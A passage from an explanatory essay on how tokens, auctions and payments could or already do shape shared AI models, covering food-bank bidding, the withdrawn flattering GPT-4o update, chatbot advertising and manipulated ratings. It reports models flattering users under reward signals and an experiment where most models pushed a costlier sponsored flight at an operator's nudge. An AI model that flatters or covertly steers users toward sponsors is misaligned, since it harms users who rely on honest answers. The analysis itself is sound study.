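which is 2.9 for 10 users, 7.5 for 1,000 and 21 for a billion. The organizer doesn't need to know how people's values are distributed, and the values of different people can be related in any way. Two hospitals that always want the same thing would violate Jackson and Sonnenschein's assumptions but not these.

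This result fits people who share a model better than the results for private goods do, but their situation differs in two ways. First, the method requires being able to exclude people from the good. A company could exclude people from a new voice or an optional writing style, but not from a change that training makes to everyone's model. Second, nobody in the paper's setting is worse off because others received the good. In the choice between X and Y, a change that benefits one user harms another, so people would want to spend tokens to prevent changes as well as to obtain them.

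### How food banks use tokens

The best-known real system allocates donated food in the United States. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes how the charity Feeding America distributes about 300 million pounds of food a year among more than 200 food banks. Until 2005, food banks waited in a queue for whatever came next. Since then, they have bid daily for truckloads of food with a currency called shares.

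Conversable Economist's *How Food Banks Use Markets* (2017) explains that each night, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day among all food banks, using a formula based on need. A food bank that has saved up more than a certain amount receives no more until it spends some.

The bids revealed preferences that the queue had hidden. Food banks would give up 116 pounds of fresh produce for one pound of pasta, according to Works in Progress' *How market design can feed the poor*. Many presumably already had local sources of produce, the kind of fact a central office may not know.

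Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that reallocating the food raised its value by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food banks also obtained food from closer by, which saved another $16 million a year. Small food banks acquired 72% more pounds of food per client than large ones. Food donations rose by more than 100 million pounds.

Prendergast helped design the new system, so he was estimating the effects of his own project. The rise in donations may also have had other causes. But food banks chose very different food once they could bid, and that is hard to explain unless the queue had been sending many of them the wrong food.

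Food was still scarce under the token system, and a food bank could lose a bid for something it badly needed. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) describes a food bank in Missouri that won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost a bid for baby formula. The formula went to a food bank in New York for 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had in its account.

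The case shows that organizations can use tokens to express how much they want something. It doesn't show that tokens can settle disputes over something they all share, because the food goes to one food bank at a time.

### What AI training would need

Tokens need a series of decisions, so they would work badly for a single one. Developers release new models and updates often, but each update changes many behaviors at once. A company would have to separate some of these into distinct questions, such as how long answers should be by default or how readily the model should discuss medication. Different people would care about different questions, as the three users cared about different rounds. Doctors could spend their tokens on medical answers and programmers on code. Tokens would do little to help people who depend on the model for everything.

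The company would also have to decide how many tokens each participant gets. Equal budgets seem natural for individuals, but a hospital might reasonably ask for more tokens than a patient gets. Feeding America could set budgets with a formula because its members agree that food should go where people are poor. Users of a model have no such common measure of need, so disputes over influence would partly become disputes over budgets. Participants would also need to know their budgets in advance, because someone who expects a refill at any moment has little reason to save.

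Even bidders who know their budget can find it hard to tell what a token is worth. In *To Spend or to Gain*, Berriaud, Elokda and colleagues (2025) point out that bidders have to learn this from experience, since tokens can't buy anything else. They design a bidding strategy that adjusts automatically and show that it performs well over time for a bidder whose competitors' bids follow a stable pattern. Software could use such a strategy for users who don't want to think about tokens, but it would still have to find out what they care about.

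Fixed budgets no longer limit people's influence if they can open more accounts. With quadratic voting, extra accounts help even if they bring no extra tokens. Someone with 100 tokens can cast 10 votes on one decision, but by splitting the tokens evenly among four accounts, they can cast 5 votes from each, or 20 in total. People could also sell their tokens, which would give the rich an advantage again.

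Feeding America can easily keep track of about 200 food banks, but limiting a chatbot's users to one account each would require proof of identity, which many would not want to give the company. A single user's tokens would also have so little effect that few people would bother to spend them carefully. As with VCG payments, it would be much easier to start with a few dozen organizations that share a model.

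Finally, participants need to see what their tokens achieved. A food bank that wins an auction receives a truckload of food, but it is harder for a user who spends tokens on shorter answers to tell what effect they had, because the model also reflects new data, other reward signals and the company's own choices. Even OpenAI could only suspect which changes had made GPT-4o flatter people. Tokens would work better for written rules, because the company could publish the result of each vote and people could check whether the rule had changed, though they would still have to test whether the model followed it.

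A visible result matters even more because tokens, unlike payments, are worth nothing to the company. People have limited budgets, so they give something up when they spend tokens, but the company has no reason to honor those tokens beyond its own promise, its reputation or a legal obligation.

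## Whether money already buys influence over deployed AI systems

A lot of money already changes hands around shared AI models, although methods that charge for influence, count votes or issue tokens all assume that the people sharing a model don't already pay to influence it. AI companies buy ratings and text, businesses pay to adapt a model to their own needs, and since February 2026 advertisers have paid to appear in ChatGPT. Few existing payments meet both conditions of a menu auction, in which the principals pay the agent and the amount depends on what the agent does.

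### Ratings and conversations from users

Nobody pays when a ChatGPT user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI uses these clicks to help teach its models how to behave, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

*Is my data used for model training?* explains that Anthropic stores the whole conversation when someone rates one of Claude's answers. Anthropic keeps this feedback for five years under the terms announced in *Updates to our consumer terms*. That may be a real sacrifice of privacy for someone who has been discussing an illness. But people give up the same privacy whether they click thumbs up or thumbs down, so the sacrifice doesn't show how much they care about the model's behavior.

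Users can also let a company train on their conversations without rating anything. OpenAI trains on individuals' conversations by default, even if they pay for a Plus or Pro plan, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. Anthropic asks people on its consumer plans for permission. If they agree, it keeps new conversations for five years instead of 30 days, but it won't use conversations they delete in future training.

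Ordinary users aren't paid for agreeing to let their conversations be used for training, and they can't set conditions on how the next model should behave. The defaults even reverse the usual advantage of wealth, because a student on the free plan contributes conversations every day unless they opt out, while a law firm on an enterprise plan contributes none unless it opts in.

In 2025, OpenAI gave some developers a daily allowance of free use in return for sharing their traffic. This was a sale of data, since the allowance didn't depend on how the company's next model behaved.

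### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of user feedback helping to change a shared model. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was flattering people too much, and it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

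The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thinks the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

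An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.2 and 0.9. The total depends on how much the clicks count:

| Weight of the clicks | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.14 |

Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 reverses the result, although no user has changed their mind.

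OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop it. The company gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their clicks, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used it. But these tests measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on them. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and sided with the users.

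Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the clicks contributed, and the company may not know either. It called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". In its first statement, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in general. Training the same update without the clicks and comparing the two models would give a better answer, but OpenAI's account includes neither such an experiment nor the weights of the signals. OpenAI also saw memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

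The case is decent evidence that ratings can affect how a model treats hundreds of millions of people, but not that anyone rated strategically. A person who clicked thumbs up on a flattering answer may simply have enjoyed it, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that users exaggerated or coordinated.

OpenAI also overruled the ratings within days, so the clicks worked more like an opinion poll than a binding vote. It wrote that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users and, as one remedy, planned to let people choose among several personalities. A user who wants a blunt assistant could then have one without changing the assistant for everyone else.

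### Paid raters, data suppliers and publishers

AI companies pay professional raters for their time and skill, as with the attorneys whom recruiters offered $400 an hour. A lawyer who hates bullet points earns the same whether or not the next model uses them, and may have to follow instructions about what counts as a good answer. The company wants these ratings to change the model, but in a direction it has chosen.

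AI companies often hire raters through suppliers, which can have interests of their own. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google planned to stop working with Scale AI, a large supplier of labeled data, after Meta agreed to buy 49% of it. Google had intended to pay Scale about $200 million that year. The reported worry was that Meta might learn about its rivals' research. A supplier's owner could also try to tilt the ratings, though this would be a breach of trust rather than a bid for influence.

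Publishers sell text to AI companies in a similar way. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. The license lets Amazon train its models on the newspaper's articles and show excerpts in products such as Alexa. Licensed text can affect a model's answers, since the model can learn facts from it or quote it, but the buyer is again the company that controls the model.

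A publisher could still pay for influence by accepting a lower price. Suppose it would normally charge $20 million but accepts $15 million because it wants its reporting to shape what the model knows. The publisher has then given up $5 million and the AI company has gained it, which economists call a transfer. However, the discount would buy a place in the training data, not a particular answer. It would become a menu auction only if the publisher offered different discounts for different behaviors and the company could deliver those behaviors.

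### Businesses that customize a model

Businesses that build services on a model pay the AI company, so money here flows in the same direction as in lobbying. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* describes enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions as the company's sources of revenue. A business customer can tell the model to use a certain tone or discuss only certain subjects. AI companies openly let such instructions affect answers, within limits the companies set.

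These instructions apply only to the customer's own service. A bank can have a formal assistant without making anyone else's formal, so it doesn't need to outbid people who prefer a casual style. To influence the shared model, a business can send OpenAI the tests it uses to evaluate answers. OpenAI may then learn where its models fall short for that business, but it hasn't promised to fix those problems.

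A customized assistant can still work against the people who use it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 23 leading models. The operator (the business that runs the assistant) gently encouraged each model to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most did.

*Just Ask for a Table* also tests ways for users to protect themselves. The most effective was a short request for a table. Averaged across ten open-source models, it reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, and with two OpenAI models it reduced the rate to zero. This could help users who suspect a hidden sponsor, but users who don't suspect one have no reason to ask for a table.

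An operator that takes commissions could run something very close to a menu auction. One airline might offer $20 for each customer who books its flight and another $30, and the operator could tell the model to favor the airline that pays more. The operator would be in the position of Bernheim and Whinston's sales agent. The travelers, who make no offers, would have to rely on the operator's goodwill or its fear of losing them.

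Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call parties such as advertisers and model providers "shadow principals" when they influence an assistant that seems to work only for its user. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* proposes to remedy this by giving AI agents that do the work of a lawyer or real estate agent the same legal duties to their users that a human in that job owes a client.

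### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising is the clearest case of outsiders bidding against one another and paying the AI company. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By the end of August, annualized ad revenue was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system and it covered 89 countries.

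ChatGPT shows ads to adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. The search-marketing firm SE Ranking tested 50,000 prompts and found that ChatGPT showed ads for 25% to 30% of commercial queries, about as often as Google's AI Mode, which answers searches with generated text (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*).

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains how advertisers bid. Each sets the most it will pay for a click or for a thousand views, and the company recommends starting at $3 to $5 per click. A "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" then selects an ad. OpenAI doesn't give the formula, but auctions of this kind usually multiply each bid by the chance of a click:

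| | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Bid per view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent maker | $4 | 5% | 20 cents |
| Campsite | $3 | 8% | 24 cents |

The campsite wins despite its lower bid. It pays the lowest bid that would still have won, $2.50 per click, or 20 cents per view on average. If the tent maker's bid equals what a click is worth to it, the tent maker also loses an average of 20 cents per view by not appearing. With a single ad space, the price is therefore a VCG payment.

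The advertisers compete for a space below the answer. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence what ChatGPT tells people, and that it labels ads and separates them from the answer. The tent maker can't offer $5 for ChatGPT to recommend its tent and $1 for ChatGPT to merely mention it. The choice of ad is the only "action" of the agent that the auction determines.

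OpenAI has kept to that promise in its public statements while expanding what it sells. In February it said that ads could not appear near sensitive topics such as health and politics. In August, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company was allowing some health and finance ads, and that its rules had changed four times since March. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. These let a business pay for a conversation between its sponsored AI agent and a user who chooses to talk to it after clicking an ad.

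Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) describes a test of "Highlighted Answers", which puts ads inside lists of recommendations. When AI Mode lists the best language apps for a trip, for example, an advertiser's app can appear on the list with a "Sponsored" label. Google's Gemini model adds what Google calls an independent explanation of the product. Advertisers can thus pay to change which options a person sees, even if they don't control the rest of the text.

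Researchers have designed auctions for the wording of an answer, but companies don't seem to use them. Qiu and Mei reviewed the main AI assistants in May 2026 and found no publicly documented system with an open auction for placing sponsored content inside generated text (*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, 2026). Microsoft puts ads below Copilot's answers. Perplexity says advertisers can't pay to appear among its related products, and Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. Google's standalone Gemini app had no ads in April, but the company was open to adding them, according to Android Authority's *Gemini’s clean chat interface may not stay ad-free for long* (2026).

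### Can outsiders check that ads don't affect answers?

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = (chance that the system recommends the product with the commercial intervention) − (chance without it)

If ChatGPT would recommend a certain tent in 20% of relevant conversations without the ad business and does so in 26% with it, the influence is 6 percentage points. OpenAI could measure this by running the same model both ways. Outsiders see only the version with ads. Comparing free accounts with ad-free ones would help, but would miss any influence that entered the model during training, because both groups might be using the same model.

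Because answers vary randomly, even a simple comparison requires many of them. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 answers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews gave to product queries. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a request. An auditor would need about 770 answers in each group being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a rise from 20% to 26% in how often one product is recommended.

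The same audit found that, when recommending products, ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. These figures don't show that anybody paid for those preferences. But a personal-sounding recommendation may well persuade people more than a list does, which might make it worth buying.

Ads could also affect answers that no advertiser has bid on. Anthropic gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore the possible causes, while a company that earns money from ads also has a reason to steer the conversation toward a purchase. Even ads in a separate box give a company a reason to keep people in the chat longer. Anthropic competes with OpenAI for subscribers, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the incentive it describes is real. OpenAI counters that its own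 measures of users' trust have not fallen. Users can't lose trust over an influence they don't notice, so these measures are weak evidence about whether the answers have changed.

Advertisers may not need to deal with the AI company. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that supply tools to AI agents and place ads in the results the model reads. Sellers can also rewrite product descriptions to get shopping agents to choose their products, and Qiu and Mei cite research in which such changes shifted market share. OpenAI's promise about its own ads does not prevent either practice.

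### Strategic and purchased ratings

There is little public evidence that people rate chatbots strategically to change how a shared model behaves. Chatbot companies hold the records that could show whether this happens. Most users also have little incentive to do this, since one rating has almost no effect and everyone shares any improvement.

The incentive is stronger on public leaderboards, where a high rank can bring customers and investment. Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing visitors two anonymous answers and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before it released its Llama 4 models. A developer that tests many versions can publish the best score and withhold the rest. If all 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average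 be about two standard errors too high.

In this case the developer acted strategically, while the visitors may all have voted honestly. Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated from a simulation in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change a model's rank. Their estimate doesn't show how often such voting happens.

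Much better evidence comes from shops and hotels. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups. Sellers typically refunded buyers who posted a five-star review. Ratings and the number of reviews rose for a short time. When the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for newer products. The researchers concluded that sellers had used the scheme mostly for low-quality products.

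In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) looked for signs of dishonest reviews by comparing the same hotels on Expedia, where only paying guests could post a review, and TripAdvisor, where anyone could. Hotels with small independent owners, who have the most to gain from faking, had about seven more positive reviews on TripAdvisor than the comparison with Expedia and with large chains would predict. Hotels next door to them had about six more negative reviews than predicted. The difference between the sites suggests that requiring people to pay before they can rate discourages fakes.

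So people can buy ratings even if a platform forbids it. Unlike a lobbyist, who pays the decision-maker, a buyer of fake reviews pays the rater. The platform gets nothing for being misled, and the people hurt by the fake ratings can't make a counteroffer. Sellers could also buy fake chatbot feedback if they came to believe that it affected which products a model recommends.

### Which channels resemble an auction?

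The table compares the channels by what the payment depends on, if there is one, and by what the companies say about their answers.

| Channel | Who pays whom? | What does payment depend on? | Does the company say it can affect answers? | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Nobody | No payment | Yes, through training | Nonbinding vote |
| Consent to training | Usually nobody | No payment in most cases | Yes, through training | Gift of data |
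| Professional ratings | AI company pays raters and suppliers | Work done | Yes, through training | Purchase of an input |
| Licensed text | AI company pays publishers | Access to the text | Yes, through training or quotation | Purchase of an input |
| Customization | Business pays AI company | Use of the model | Yes, in that business's service | Purchase of a private version |
| ChatGPT ads | Advertisers pay OpenAI | Views or clicks | No | Auction for space beside the answer |
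| Highlighted Answers | Advertisers pay Google | Results of the ad | Yes, as a labeled entry in a list | Partial menu auction |

Advertising meets most of the conditions of the efficiency theorem. Advertisers pay money, the company values it, and the company can deliver what it agreed to. The missing condition is a separate price for each possible answer, which OpenAI deliberately leaves out of ChatGPT's auction.

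Adding it would not make the outcome efficient for users, because the bidders would be the companies that want to sell them something, and users have no comparable way to bid for an honest recommendation. They can pay for a plan without ads, but that plan gives them the same protection whether a biased answer would cost them $5 or $5,000.
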